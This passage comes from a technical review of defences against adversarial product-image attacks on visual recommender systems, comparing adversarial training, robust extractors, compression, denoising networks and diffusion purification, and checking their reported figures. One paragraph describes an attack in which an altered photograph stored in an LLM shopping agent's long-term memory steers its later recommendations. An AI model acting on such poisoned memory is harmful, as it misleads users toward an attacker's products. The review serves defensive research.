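AMR therefore trains the model to keep the chosen item ahead even after 2ρ‖g‖ is subtracted from its lead. Training can widen the lead or shorten g, and a shorter g makes the score less sensitive to the picture. In the four-item example from the first section, g is (2, 1, 1), with a length of 2.45, and item A leads item B by 0.3. With ρ = 0.1, the amount subtracted is 0.49, so B moves ahead of A by 0.19 and the loss for this pair rises from 0.55 to 0.79.

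AMR also improved ordinary recommendations. Tang and colleagues ranked each user's held-out item against 999 random ones. HR@10 rose from 0.183 to 0.203 on Pinterest and from 0.175 to 0.186 on Amazon women's products, though each pass through the training data took about three times as long. When they perturbed the features at test time, NDCG@10 fell by these amounts:

| Limit ρ | VBPR, Pinterest | AMR, Pinterest | VBPR, Amazon | AMR, Amazon |
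|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 8.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 11.9% | 6.2% | 30.4% | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 31.8% | 18.4% | 67.7% | 20.2% |

### Why AMR does not stop pixel attacks

Altered pixels can move the features much further than this. In tests by Anelli and colleagues on Amazon Men, PGD with a pixel budget of 4 changed ResNet50's 2,048 features by a mean square of 0.0369, which is a shift of length √(2,048 × 0.0369), or about 8.7. A budget of 8 gave a shift of about 16.6. Tang and colleagues got the best accuracy with ρ = 0.1 on Pinterest and ρ = 1 on Amazon, and accuracy fell quickly above those values. If the two teams' features have a similar scale, AMR trains the recommender to withstand shifts roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than a nearly invisible pixel attack causes.

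AMR's score is linear in Δ, so for a single triple one step already finds the worst perturbation, and a more thorough search would not close this gap. AMR builds on adversarial personalised ranking (APR), which perturbs the learned user and item vectors, and for APR a more thorough search does matter. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) tests APR against perturbations computed in several steps and calls for new defences. In Merra's experiments on music data, multi-step perturbations with a limit of about 0.1 did more damage than single-step ones with a limit of 0.5.

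Liu and Larson tested adversarial training against INSA, their attack with full access, and against EXPA and c-SEMA, which borrow from a bestseller. The average HR@5 of cold items was:

| Attack | VBPR, Amazon Men | AMR, Amazon Men | VBPR, Tradesy | AMR, Tradesy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 0.0013 |
| INSA | 0.2678 | 0.7476 | 0.0783 | 0.2858 |
| EXPA | 0.0150 | 0.0185 | 0.0048 | 0.0039 |
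| c-SEMA | 0.0027 | 0.0007 | 0.0048 | 0.0047 |

INSA was about three times as successful against AMR as against VBPR, and Liu and Larson do not explain why. AMR may rely more on pictures. Tang and colleagues found that, on Pinterest, AMR raised HR@10 by 74% for items absent from training, which the model can rank only by their pictures, but by 6% for other items. Liu and Larson may also have tested a somewhat different method, because they describe AMR as perturbing the model's parameters instead of the image features.

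Anelli and colleagues followed Tang and colleagues' training settings and got mixed results. They altered the pictures of one category with PGD at a budget of 8 and counted that category's items in the top-50 lists. On Amazon Men, the number grew by a factor of 2.5 under VBPR and 6.2 under AMR. On Amazon Women, AMR did better, with a factor of 1.3 compared with 2.7 for VBPR, and on Tradesy the two were about equal. AMR is therefore not a reliable defence against altered pictures, even if an operator adopts it for accuracy. Merra, Anelli and colleagues (2023) similarly note that AMR is effective against perturbed features, but that Liu and Larson's attacks on product images have tested its limits.

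### UAT-MC: a larger limit, and text as well as images

In *Band Together*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) got much better results from the same kind of training with a larger perturbation limit. Their method, untargeted adversarial training with multimodal coordination (UAT-MC), protects recommenders that use product texts as well as images. A platform cannot know in advance which item a seller will promote, so UAT-MC treats every item as a possible target. Like AMR, it perturbs both items in each triple, but it changes their image and text vectors by up to 10% of each vector's length.

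When an attacker promotes one item to many users by adding up all their gradients, different users may dominate the sum for images and the sum for text. The coordination addresses this mismatch. Suppose an item needs 1.5 more points to enter any user's list. If the new image adds 1 point for one group of users and the new text adds 1 point for another, nobody sees the item. If both changes add 1 point for the same group, the item's score rises by 2 points for those users and it enters their lists.

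Xian and colleagues measured the overlap between the two groups by dividing the number of users in both by the number in either. This ratio averaged between 0.26 and 0.58, depending on the dataset and recommender. At those ratios, two groups of 100 users would share about 42 to 73 members.

To train against a coordinated attack, UAT-MC computes the gradients of the perturbed ranking loss L′ with respect to the image and text perturbations, Γ_v and Γ_t. It then looks for perturbations that increase

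L′ + α[cos(Γ_v⁺, Γ_t⁺) + cos(Γ_v⁻, Γ_t⁻)]

The plus and minus signs mark the chosen and unchosen items, and α weights the alignment. A cosine of 1 means the image and text gradients point in the same direction. The model then updates its parameters on the ordinary loss plus λ times the perturbed loss, as in AMR.

The tests used three Amazon datasets and two recommenders. One was a version of VBPR that includes text, and the other was MMGCN, which passes image and text information along a graph of users and items. The attacker had full access and promoted 100 random items, one at a time, each with only five interactions. On the Baby dataset, PGD raised the average share of VBPR users with the promoted item in their top 50 (Hit@50) from 0.667% to 4.111%, or from about 130 to about 800 of the 19,445 users. PGD with aligned gradients raised it to 4.143%.

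The table gives Hit@50 for the aligned PGD attack and the change in Recall@10 on unaltered data. Recall@10 is the share of held-out items that the recommender places in the top ten. UAT is the same training without alignment.

| Dataset and recommender | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, UAT | Attack, UAT-MC | Recall@10 with UAT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, VBPR | 0.667% | 4.143% | 2.451% | 1.544% | −5% |
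| Baby, MMGCN | 0.622% | 3.421% | 0.516% | 0.520% | −17% |
| Sports, VBPR | 0.025% | 7.279% | 0.029% | 0.026% | −13% |
| Sports, MMGCN | 0.024% | 0.581% | 0.044% | 0.041% | −18% |
| Clothing, VBPR | 0.036% | 1.438% | 0.312% | 0.038% | −13% |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 0.014% | 9.134% | 0.036% | 0.032% | −8% |

On average across the aligned FGSM and PGD attacks, UAT removed 43% to 99.95% of the relative gain in Hit@50, and UAT-MC removed 71% to 99.96%.

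Alignment made a large difference only for VBPR on Baby and Clothing. The reason is unclear, because alignment hardly strengthened the attack. UAT-MC was slightly less accurate than UAT in both cases, so some of the extra protection may come from a different balance between accuracy and robustness.

Xian and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable, but a shop might not want to give up 13% of its recall. It should compare this loss with what it would lose by removing the image term altogether, which may be less if its recommender gains little from images.

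UAT-MC has not yet been tested on altered pictures, because Xian and colleagues perturbed the image and text vectors directly. The pixel attack above shifted the feature vector by 8.7, which would exceed the 10% limit unless the vector had a length of at least 87. ResNet50 usually produces shorter vectors than that.

Training with too small a limit can leave most of an attack's effect in place. On Baby, an FGSM attack with a limit of 10% raised the Hit@50 of items under undefended VBPR by 479%. The increase was still 413% after UAT-MC training with a limit of 5%, and 144% after training with a limit of 10%. On Sports, the corresponding increases were 25,723%, 2,357% and 10%. None of the attacks exceeded the largest training limit. An operator using this method should first measure how far altered pixels can move the features, then train with a limit at least that large and check how much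 accuracy remains.

### Extractors trained on attacked pictures

If the required limit is too large, the operator can look for an extractor whose features move less. Adversarial training of an image classifier seeks weights w that solve

min over w of Σ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; w)

L is the classification loss, y is the correct label of photograph x, and δ is a perturbation within the pixel budget. For each batch of photographs, the training program computes an attack and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked photographs correctly. This is slow because an attack such as PGD needs several passes through the network. *Free adversarial training* uses each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation, which makes training 3 to 30 times faster.

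Anelli and colleagues used ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet by each of these methods with a budget of 4. They tested the extractors on reduced versions of Amazon Men, Amazon Women and Tradesy, with 1,670 to 7,371 items each. The attacks were designed to make the extractor classify sandals as running shoes, jerseys and T-shirts as bras, and suits as trench coats.

The new extractors were much harder to fool. On Amazon Men, the success rate of PGD at a budget of 4 fell from 97% to 18% with adversarial training and 15% with the free version. The mean squared change in features was more than 1,000 times smaller. The Carlini and Wagner attack still succeeded 48% of the time with adversarial training and 42% with the free version.

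The results for recommendations were harder to interpret. The table shows how many items from the attacked category appeared in an average top-20 list under VBPR:

| Dataset | Extractor training | No attack | FGSM, ε = 4 | PGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| Amazon Men | Adversarial | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Amazon Men | Free adversarial | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
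| Amazon Women | Ordinary | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.45 |
| Amazon Women | Adversarial | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Amazon Women | Free adversarial | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Tradesy | Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.52 | 1.70 |
| Tradesy | Adversarial | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Tradesy | Free adversarial | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Anelli and colleagues conclude that a robust extractor does not guarantee a robust recommender, because the attacked categories still became more common. They explain that a change in ranking depends more on how far the features move than on whether the classifier is fooled. The training method is another reason for doubt, because it trains the network to keep its class labels stable, while a recommender also uses differences between items of the same class. If the new features vary less, the recommender can also learn larger values in E, which would magnify small shifts again.

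However, their figures suggest that the extractors helped more than this conclusion implies. With the adversarially trained extractor on Amazon Men, the number of sandals doubled under the weakest attack and was between 0.59 and 0.67 under all the others, even though the Carlini and Wagner attack changed the features 85 times as much as FGSM at a budget of 4. If the attacks had caused the doubling, stronger ones should have had a larger effect.

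The retraining on altered pictures is a more likely cause, and it also changed the recommenders' overall accuracy. With the adversarially trained extractor, Recall@20 fell from 0.0193 before the attacks to about 0.0125 after them, a large drop for a change to one category's pictures. Comparing the attacked recommenders with each other is therefore safer. Under PGD at a budget of 8, the robust extractors reduced the number of items from the attacked category by 56% to 72%.

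Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues studied the subject again in *A Study of Defensive Methods to Protect Visual Recommendation Against Adversarial Manipulation* (2021). Merra extended the tests to 156 combinations of extractors, attacks, recommenders and datasets, and warned against relying on robust extractors. Merra again included the altered pictures in the training data, so the tests do not establish how a fixed recommender would respond.

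An operator can test this by retraining once on unaltered images with a robust extractor, then keeping the recommender fixed and attacking its scores with INSA. The experiment takes little work because adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 are already available. Accuracy seems unlikely to fall much, since before any attack, VBPR's Recall@20 on Amazon Men was higher with both robust extractors than with the ordinary one, and AMR's was only slightly lower.

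### Compression and fewer grey levels

Compression needs no training. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine patterns less precisely. This can remove much of the pixel noise that an attack adds. *Bit-depth reduction* rounds each pixel value to one of fewer levels. Going from 8 bits to 5, for example, leaves 32 levels, spaced 8 of the original levels apart.

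Rounding pixel values can leave much of an attack in place. Suppose the attacker raises many pixel values by 4, the defence rounds in steps of 8, and the original values are spread evenly between the rounding thresholds. About half of the values cross a threshold and rise by 8, and the rest do not change, so the average rise is still 4. Rounding can erase the perturbation on a plain white background, where the original values are all the same, but on a textured product it mostly adds noise.

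Liu and Larson tested increasingly strong JPEG compression and bit depths from 7 down to 2 on 100 altered cold items. They counted a defence as successful if it lowered the items' HR@5 to the average for unaltered cold items. Across 12 combinations of recommender, dataset and compression method, some level of compression stopped EXPA in eight but INSA in only one, DVBPR on Tradesy. With VBPR, both compression methods stopped EXPA on both datasets, and neither stopped INSA on either.

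This was a demanding test because Liu and Larson normally used a pixel budget of 32, and compression may remove more of a weaker perturbation. They also did not report partial success, such as halving an item's exposure. In the experiments on video covers described earlier, re-encoding stopped a pixel attack almost completely. The benefit of compression evidently depends a lot on the attack and the platform's processing, so an operator has to measure it with its own upload process.

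The platform would have to compress unaltered pictures too. Liu and Larson point out that a picture reduced to 10% of its original size, or to 2 or 3 bits, probably contains little information about the item. They did not measure how much accuracy the recommender loses at each compression level. A platform can measure this by extracting features from compressed copies of the whole catalogue, retraining the recommender and comparing its accuracy on cold items. Shoppers can still see the original pictures, since only the extractor needs the compressed copies.

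### Freezing the picture

Liu and Larson's rule freezes an item's picture once the item begins to collect interactions, so a seller cannot build up sales with a genuine photograph and then replace it with an altered one. The rule works equally well against noise, pasted-in images of bestsellers and pictures from a diffusion model, because it does not depend on how the seller altered the picture.

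An item's first picture remains unprotected, and many items have no purchases yet to support their rank. In Tang and colleagues' data, 46% of the test items on Amazon and 53% on Pinterest did not appear in the training set. On Tradesy, where most items sell only once, an item may be sold before the rule applies to it.

Freezing can even preserve a successful attack. If an altered first picture brings in clicks and purchases, the next training run gives the item a favourable vector γ_i, and the rule keeps the altered picture. The platform itself therefore needs to be able to replace a frozen picture. Removing the picture's effect on the score will not undo the advantage the item has already gained from those early sales.

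Honest sellers sometimes need new photographs too, for example when the packaging changes. The platform could show shoppers the new photograph but still rank the item by the features of the old one until someone approves the change. Sellers would then not get a second chance to manipulate the score.

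## Reconstructing images before features are extracted

JPEG compression discards fine detail by the same rule in every picture. A *reconstruction* network instead learns from examples which detail to remove. It sits between the upload and the feature extractor and outputs a cleaned picture T(x), so the simplified VBPR score becomes

s(u,i) = γ_u·(γ_i + E f(T(x_i)))

The extractor f, the matrix E, and the user and item vectors do not change, so a platform can add the network without retraining its recommender.

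When the network T cleans an altered picture x*, the resulting features f(T(x*)) should be close to those of the honest picture x, f(x). Cleaning an honest picture should also keep its features, f(T(x)), close to f(x). The second requirement matters because almost all uploads are honest, and a network that distorts them would reshuffle the ranking even without an attack. Merra, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Denoise to Protect*, and Yin and colleagues have trained networks of this kind on product images.

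### Why looking like the original is not enough

T can be trained to make the cleaned picture match the honest one pixel by pixel, but a small remaining error can still carry much of the attack. In Merra's earlier tests on Amazon Men, a one-step attack with a budget of 4 grey levels raised VBPR scores by 2.24 on average, or about 0.56 per level. If a network removed three of the four levels at every pixel value, the picture would look perfect, but the item's score would still be about 0.56 too high.

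If all pixel values matter equally, a random error of one level at every pixel value would typically change the score by only about 0.0014. Both errors have the same mean square, so a loss that only compares pixels penalises the harmful error no more than the harmless one. Both teams therefore also compare the features extracted from the two pictures.

### AiD, a network that predicts the noise

Merra and colleagues' Adversarial Image Denoiser (AiD) is a *U-Net*, an image network with two halves. The encoder shrinks the picture in stages into coarser maps, in which each position describes a larger area. The decoder then enlarges the coarsest map back to full size. Links between the halves pass each encoder map to the decoder stage of the same size, so the coarsest map does not have to preserve fine detail.

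The output d(x*) is an estimate of the attacker's perturbation, which AiD subtracts from the upload:

x̂ = x* − d(x*)

For an honest picture the correct output is zero everywhere, which should be easier to learn than redrawing the product. Training minimises

L = ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ + η·(1/|U|) Σ_u (s(u,i) − ŝ(u,i))²

The first term is the distance between the features of the honest picture x and the cleaned picture x̂. In the second term, s and ŝ are the scores of user u's item with x and x̂, U is the set of all users, and η is the term's weight.

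The second term is useful because some feature errors matter to the ranking and others do not. Take the four-item example from the first section, with its two users (2, 1) and (−1, 1), and compare two errors that a denoiser might leave behind:

| Error left in the features | Length | Change in first user's score | Change in second user's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
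| (0.1, 0, 0.1) | 0.14 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The first error is longer, so the feature term penalises it more, but E maps it to zero and no user's ranking changes. The score term is 0 for the first error and 0.09 for the second. Without squaring, the second error's +0.3 and −0.3 would average to zero. The score term also ties AiD to one set of user vectors and one matrix E, so a platform would have to retest the denoiser, and perhaps retrain it, each time it retrains the recommender.

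Merra and colleagues kept the extractor and recommender fixed while training AiD. They used η = 0 for the first 50 epochs, so that AiD first learned to restore features, and η = 1 for the next 50. They selected the version with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. The printed pseudocode instead computes the validation loss on the training images, so anyone rebuilding AiD should also check the published code.

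### What AiD learned from

For each dataset, Merra and colleagues picked 200 random items and altered their pictures with two white-box attacks, INSA and the sign attack. INSA raises an item's total score across all users, and the sign attack is based on Cohen and colleagues' white-box method. The budget was a random whole number from 1 to 16, and the attacks ran for one, four or eight steps. The researchers used 160 items for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing.

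AiD was tested on new items but with the same attacks it was trained on, so the results below apply to a defender who has correctly guessed which attacks to expect.

These are the average changes in the attacked items' scores, with one step and a budget of 4. AMR is the adversarially trained version of VBPR from the previous section.

| Dataset | Attack | VBPR | VBPR with AiD | AMR | AMR with AiD |
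|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Boys & Girls | INSA | 0.83 | 0.14 | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| Amazon Boys & Girls | Sign | 1.85 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Amazon Men | INSA | 2.22 | 0.56 | 2.24 | 0.61 |
| Amazon Men | Sign | 2.24 | 1.00 | 2.51 | 1.10 |
| Pinterest | INSA | 1.91 | 0.49 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| Pinterest | Sign | 1.89 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.33 |

Under VBPR, AiD removed 74% to 83% of the shift caused by INSA but only 31% to 66% of the shift caused by the sign attack. Adding AMR reduced the remaining shift in three of the six cases and increased it in the other three, so combining the two defences does not reliably protect better than AiD alone.

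Merra and colleagues also tried budgets of 4, 8 and 16 with up to eight steps. On Amazon Boys & Girls, INSA's shift grew to more than 3 without AiD but stayed below 1 with it. They describe this as a test against increasingly strong attacks, but all the strengths were within the range used to train AiD. They tested only INSA, which they chose because AiD left the smallest shifts against it. It is unknown how well AiD defends against stronger versions of the sign attack, against which it is less effective.

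### The failures on Pinterest

To measure the effect on the lists themselves, Merra and colleagues compared how much the attack changed the items' exposure with and without the defence:

RR@50 = |relative change in HR@50 with the defence / relative change without it|

RR stands for ranking robustness. A value of 0 means the defence cancelled the attack's effect, 1 means it made no difference, and above 1 means exposure changed more with the defence than without it.

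| Dataset | Attack | AMR | AiD | AMR with AiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Boys & Girls | INSA | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Amazon Boys & Girls | Sign | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Amazon Men | INSA | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Amazon Men | Sign | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Pinterest | INSA | 3.24 | 1.12 | 0.04 |
| Pinterest | Sign | 11.90 | 3.33 | 3.58 |

On Amazon Men, AiD left a quarter of INSA's shift in scores but only 9% of its effect on exposure. This is presumably because most items no longer gained enough to outrank competing items.

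On Pinterest, AiD failed against both attacks. Merra and colleagues explain that the attacks had little effect there in the first place, so the formula divides by a small number. Merra's earlier figures support them. Those tests have the same prediction shifts, so they appear to be the same experiments, and they give the changes in exposure without a defence. Multiplying those changes by RR gives a rough estimate of what remained with AiD:

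| Dataset | Attack | Change without AiD | Estimated change with AiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men | INSA | 187% | 17% |
| Amazon Men | Sign | 169% | 13% |
| Pinterest | INSA | 21% | 24% |
| Pinterest | Sign | 5% | 17% |

By this estimate, AiD did only slightly worse on Pinterest than on Amazon Men. The last row is still a concern because exposure changed by 5% under the sign attack alone but by 17% with AiD in place. AiD's own changes to the pictures probably caused at least part of that 17%. RR uses an absolute value, so we cannot tell from the figures whether the items gained or lost exposure. With only 20 test items, much of the change could also be due to chance.

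Merra and colleagues do not report a test of AiD on unaltered pictures, which would show how much damage it does by itself. Their algorithm gives the network only altered pictures as input, so training does not directly teach it to leave unaltered ones unchanged. An operator should run the whole catalogue through AiD before any attack and check how much the ranking changes.

### Residual blocks and global self-attention

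Yin and colleagues built a different network, which outputs the cleaned picture and never reduces its size. It consists mainly of *residual blocks*, each of which adds a learned correction to its input, h + F(h), so a block can leave its input unchanged by learning to output zero from F. The number of these blocks is nine in the paper's text but ten in the caption of its architecture diagram. A *transformer block* follows them, and convolutions at the beginning and end of the network convert between pixels and internal features.

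A convolution computes each output from a small neighbourhood, here usually 3 × 3 positions. If each residual block contains two such convolutions, as is common, then after the initial 9 × 9 convolution and nine blocks, each position depends on a window of 45 × 45 pixels, about 4% of a 224 × 224 image.

*Global self-attention*, the main operation in a transformer block, has no such window. For every position p, learned matrices produce three vectors: a query q_p, a key k_p and a value v_p. The output at p is a weighted average of the values at all positions r:

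o_p = Σ_r a_pr·v_r, with a_pr = exp(q_p·k_r/√d) / Σ_t exp(q_p·k_t/√d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weight a_pr is large when the query at p matches the key at r, even if the two positions are far apart. At full resolution, 50,176 positions would give about 2.5 billion weights, so practical versions usually group pixels into patches first.

Yin and colleagues argue that a global filter is well suited to removing FGSM and PGD perturbations because these are local. This might work on a white background or a repeating fabric pattern, where many patches are alike. If 100 similar patches each had an independent error of 16 levels up or down, their average would be off by only about 1.6 levels. Attention can find matching patches across the whole picture, while a convolution can average only nearby ones.

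The argument has gaps, though. Both attacks change nearly every pixel, so the perturbation is not local and leaves little of the picture intact for comparison. The errors are also not independent, because the attacker chooses their signs to push the same score. If the extractor responds similarly to similar patches, their errors may point the same way, and averaging the patches would preserve those errors.

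Yin and colleagues ran two ablations, which repeat a test with one component removed. One removed the detector and its loss, and the other removed the perceptual loss described below. Neither tested the effect of the transformer block's attention separately, so the framework's results are not evidence that the block works better than one more residual block would.

### Pixel loss, perceptual loss and training

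Two parts of the training loss concern the picture itself. The *pixel loss* is the squared difference between the honest and the cleaned picture:

L_pix = Σ ‖x − x̂‖²

The *perceptual loss* compares the two pictures at three intermediate stages of ResNet50:

L_perc = Σ_l ‖φ_l(x) − φ_l(x̂)‖

where φ_l is the output of stage l. A perturbation that is tiny in the pixels grows as it passes through the network, so it shows up more clearly at these stages. According to Yin and colleagues, the pixel loss produces a slightly blurred picture, which filters out the perturbation, and the perceptual loss preserves detail. When they left out the perceptual loss, HR@10 under PGD on Amazon Men fell from 0.272 to 0.223.

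The full loss is

L = L_pix + L_perc + 100·L_contr + 0.1·L_BPR

L_contr trains the detector, which the next section covers. L_BPR is the recommender's ranking loss, computed on cleaned pictures. The recommender's parameters stay fixed, so this term can change only the pictures. Like AiD's score term, it uses the recommender's output. But AiD's term is meant to keep the scores the same as before, while L_BPR favours any change that ranks liked items higher.

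The reconstruction network first trained for about ten epochs on unaltered images and images altered with FGSM, then for another three on unaltered, FGSM and PGD images in roughly equal shares. The perturbation budget was 16 throughout. A platform would also need training examples from its own catalogue, though Yin and colleagues say two or three epochs are enough to adapt the network to a new dataset.

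### Random resizing and padding

Yin and colleagues optionally add a random step after reconstruction. It shrinks the cleaned picture to n × n pixels, with n drawn at random between 212 and 224, and places it at a random position in a black 224 × 224 frame. The attacker has matched each pixel's change to the extractor's response at that exact position. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and padding shifts them, so the changes no longer match that response. The features of an ordinary photograph change much less, because moving a product by a few pixels barely alters how it looks.

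The step needs no training, and Yin and colleagues use it only at test time. A picture of size n fits into the frame in (225 − n)² positions, so there are only 819 possible combinations of size and position. An attacker who knows of the defence could optimise a picture for the average of these, a kind of attack that a later section discusses.

A platform normally extracts features once per upload and stores them, so each picture gets one random draw. A seller can get another draw by uploading the same file again, and can repeat this until one gives the result they want. Averaging the features over several draws would make repeated uploads less useful, but would require extra passes through the extractor.

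### How much accuracy comes back

Yin and colleagues tested the network against their untargeted attack, which lowers the scores of liked items and raises those of others. In the 2025 version of the paper, they ranked each user's held-out item against 100 random rivals. An earlier version of the same paper used 20 rivals. The table gives HR@10 for VBPR on Amazon Men, with a budget of 16:

| Pictures | Defence | 100 rivals (2025) | 20 rivals (earlier) |
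|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 0.426 | 0.713 |
| FGSM | None | 0.029 | 0.047 |
| FGSM | Reconstruction | 0.410 | 0.667 |
| PGD | None | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PGD | Reconstruction | 0.089 | 0.145 |
| PGD | Reconstruction, random resizing | 0.272 | 0.442 |
| Random order, for comparison | – | 0.099 | 0.476 |

The network restores nearly all of the accuracy lost to FGSM attacks. It is much less effective against PGD, where reconstruction alone brings HR@10 back to only 0.089, below the 0.099 that ranking the 101 candidates at random would give. Adding random resizing raises HR@10 to 0.272, or 64% of the clean result.

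PGD images made up about a third of the training data in the last three epochs, so the poor result under PGD is not due to an unfamiliar attack. Three epochs is a short time, and longer training might help. Another possible explanation is that PGD leaves changes this kind of network cannot separate from genuine detail.

Unlike Merra and colleagues, Yin and colleagues measured the effect on unaltered pictures. In the earlier version, HR@10 on clean Amazon Men pictures was 0.713 with and without reconstruction, and 0.711 with random resizing added. This is the framework's most reassuring result for an operator, because a filter that barely reduces accuracy could be worth having even if it stops only weak attacks. AMR did not help in the same tests, where its HR@10 was 0.043 under FGSM and zero under PGD.

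Yin and colleagues also found that reconstruction restored less accuracy as the budget rose. An operator would also want to see plain BPR's score in the same test. BPR doesn't use images, so altered ones can't affect it, and a defended VBPR that scores lower than BPR under attack offers no advantage during that attack.

### What the arithmetic shows

Several figures in the framework's tables do not fit together.

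In the last two columns of the table above, each nonzero result for attacked pictures in the 2025 version is about 0.615 times the earlier one, within rounding. The same factor applies to HR@5 on clean pictures (0.3122 in 2025, 0.5074 earlier) and NDCG@10 under PGD with random resizing (0.1257 in 2025, 0.2043 earlier). Clean HR@10 is an exception, with a factor of 0.598. Going from 20 rivals to 100 would not normally scale different results by one factor, because the factor is 0.21 for a random order and 1 for a perfect recommender.

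The results under PGD also contradict each other if they describe the same trained network. When an item ranks in the top ten against 100 rivals, at most nine of them rank above it. Against a random 20 of those rivals, the item would rank in the top five at least 98% of the time. An HR@10 of 0.272 in the longer test therefore implies an HR@5 of at least 0.267 in the shorter one, but the earlier version gives 0.241.

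The 2025 version reports clean results on Amazon Men of 0.3122 for HR@5 and 0.1123 for NDCG@5. Under the definition given earlier, these figures cannot both be right. A hit in fifth place contributes 1/log₂6, or 0.387, and a hit in any higher place contributes more, so NDCG@5 must be at least 0.3122 × 0.387 = 0.1208. The earlier version's table does not have this conflict.

Another regularity in the ablation results is that NDCG@10 under PGD is 0.462 times HR@10 in all three configurations. HR@10 was 0.2719 and NDCG@10 was 0.1257 for the full framework, compared with 0.2230 and 0.1031 without the perceptual loss, and 0.1661 and 0.0768 without the detector. The ratio depends on where in the top ten the hits fall, and in the earlier version's results for Amazon Men it varies between 0.39 and 0.58.

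The defended results for DVBPR and VBPR also differ by a factor of about 1.112, so they should not count as independent evidence that the framework works with a second recommender.

None of this shows which figures are correct. In both versions, reconstruction restores most of the accuracy lost to FGSM, but reconstruction alone leaves the recommender worse than chance under PGD. The versions differ on random resizing. Its result of 0.272 against 100 rivals is almost three times the chance level, while its result of 0.442 against 20 rivals is slightly below chance. Anyone who plans to rely on the higher figure would first need to check it against the tables in Yin and colleagues' journal article of September 2025, and then repeat the test with a full ranking of the catalogue.

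### Promotion attacks, measured by score

Chen and colleagues criticised the framework for covering only untargeted white-box attacks. The 2025 version adds promotion attacks on Amazon Men, which are closer to what a dishonest seller would do. Besides INSA, these were EXPA, which imitates the features of a popular item, and TAaMR, which makes the classifier see a popular category. The table shows the average change in the attacked items' VBPR scores before and after the defence:

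| Attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSA | 1.24 → 0.02 | 2.87 → 0.08 | 4.25 → 0.12 | 7.13 → 0.32 |
| EXPA | 1.19 → 0.02 | 2.83 → 0.07 | 5.30 → 0.12 | 8.03 → 0.30 |
| TAaMR with FGSM | 2.57 → 0.12 | 3.98 → 0.22 | 6.38 → 0.33 | 10.57 → 0.54 |
| TAaMR with PGD | 3.13 → 0.27 | 4.24 → 0.43 | 7.37 → 0.98 | 11.67 → 1.58 |

The framework removed 86% to 98% of the shift. If Yin and colleagues used the network from their other tests, it had not been trained on these attacks, and the result would be strong evidence that it generalises. AiD removed 75% of INSA's shift on Amazon Men at a budget of 4, but Merra and colleagues used a smaller version of the dataset and a single attack step, so these results cannot be used to rank the two defences.

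Yin and colleagues report only prediction shift for these attacks. This is the average change in an item's score, though they describe it as a change in rank, and it is a poor guide to how many users see the item. Only the attacked items' HR@k would show whether the remaining shifts of 0.02 to 0.32 for INSA and EXPA are as harmless as they look.

Without a defence, TAaMR surprisingly produced larger prediction shifts than INSA at every budget, even though TAaMR uses no user vectors and INSA directly maximises what prediction shift measures. In Merra's comparison on Amazon Men, INSA raised scores and TAaMR slightly lowered them, so the two studies' results conflict on which attack is more dangerous.

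### Purification with diffusion models

AiD and the framework of Yin and colleagues both learn from altered pictures. A diffusion model, which trains on ordinary photographs only, offers a way to avoid this. *Diffusion purification* first adds random noise n to the upload,

xₜ = √a·x* + √(1 − a)·n

and then lets the model remove the noise in steps. The hope is that the attacker's perturbation disappears together with the noise, because the model steers the picture towards what ordinary photographs look like. The number a sets the trade-off. A lower a adds more noise and removes more of the attack, but the model then has to invent more of the product.

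*Manipulating Visually-aware Federated Recommender Systems and Its Countermeasures* (2023) applies image reconstruction to federated recommenders, in which users' devices help train the model and share its parameters with a central server. The attacker gradually alters an item's picture during training. The proposed defence uses a diffusion model to purify every uploaded picture and to detect altered ones.

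Qian (2026), in *Visual Inception*, studied shopping agents based on large language models, which store users' photographs in long-term memory and consult them when planning later recommendations. The attacker alters a photograph so that the agent later recommends what the attacker wants. This succeeded in 82.3% of cases without a defence and in 45.2% with diffusion purification alone. Qian notes that attacks with larger budgets still got through. These agents are a different kind of system from VBPR, so the figures do not carry over to it, but they are a reason not to rely on purification by itself.

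Purification took 0.3 seconds per picture in Qian's tests. At that speed, one machine would need about nine hours to process the 110,636 items in Amazon Men, which is practical because a platform has to purify each picture only once.

Qian also warns against stopping the cleaning once the picture's features are stable and close to those of the upload, because the upload already contains the attack and this rule would preserve it. Qian's method instead compares the features with the average of the user's earlier, harmless pictures, or with a category average for new users. This might work less well on a shopping platform, because pulling a shoe's features towards those of the average shoe could also remove whatever makes that shoe appeal to particular shoppers.

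Adding noise may not drown out an attack, even when the noise is much larger. With a = 0.9 and pixels scaled from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 grey levels, ten times the size of a 4-level attack. But the effects of random pixel changes on the score mostly cancel out. If the score were linear over that range, the attack's effect would still be about 37 times the standard deviation of the noise's effect. Purification therefore depends on the model redrawing the picture without the perturbation.

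The diffusion attack IPDGI relies on its perturbations surviving when a diffusion model reconstructs the image. It increased exposure only slightly, which is weak evidence that they survive. However, a diffusion model's output already resembles an ordinary photograph, so a purifier of the same type may correct little in it.

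## Detecting altered images and setting a threshold

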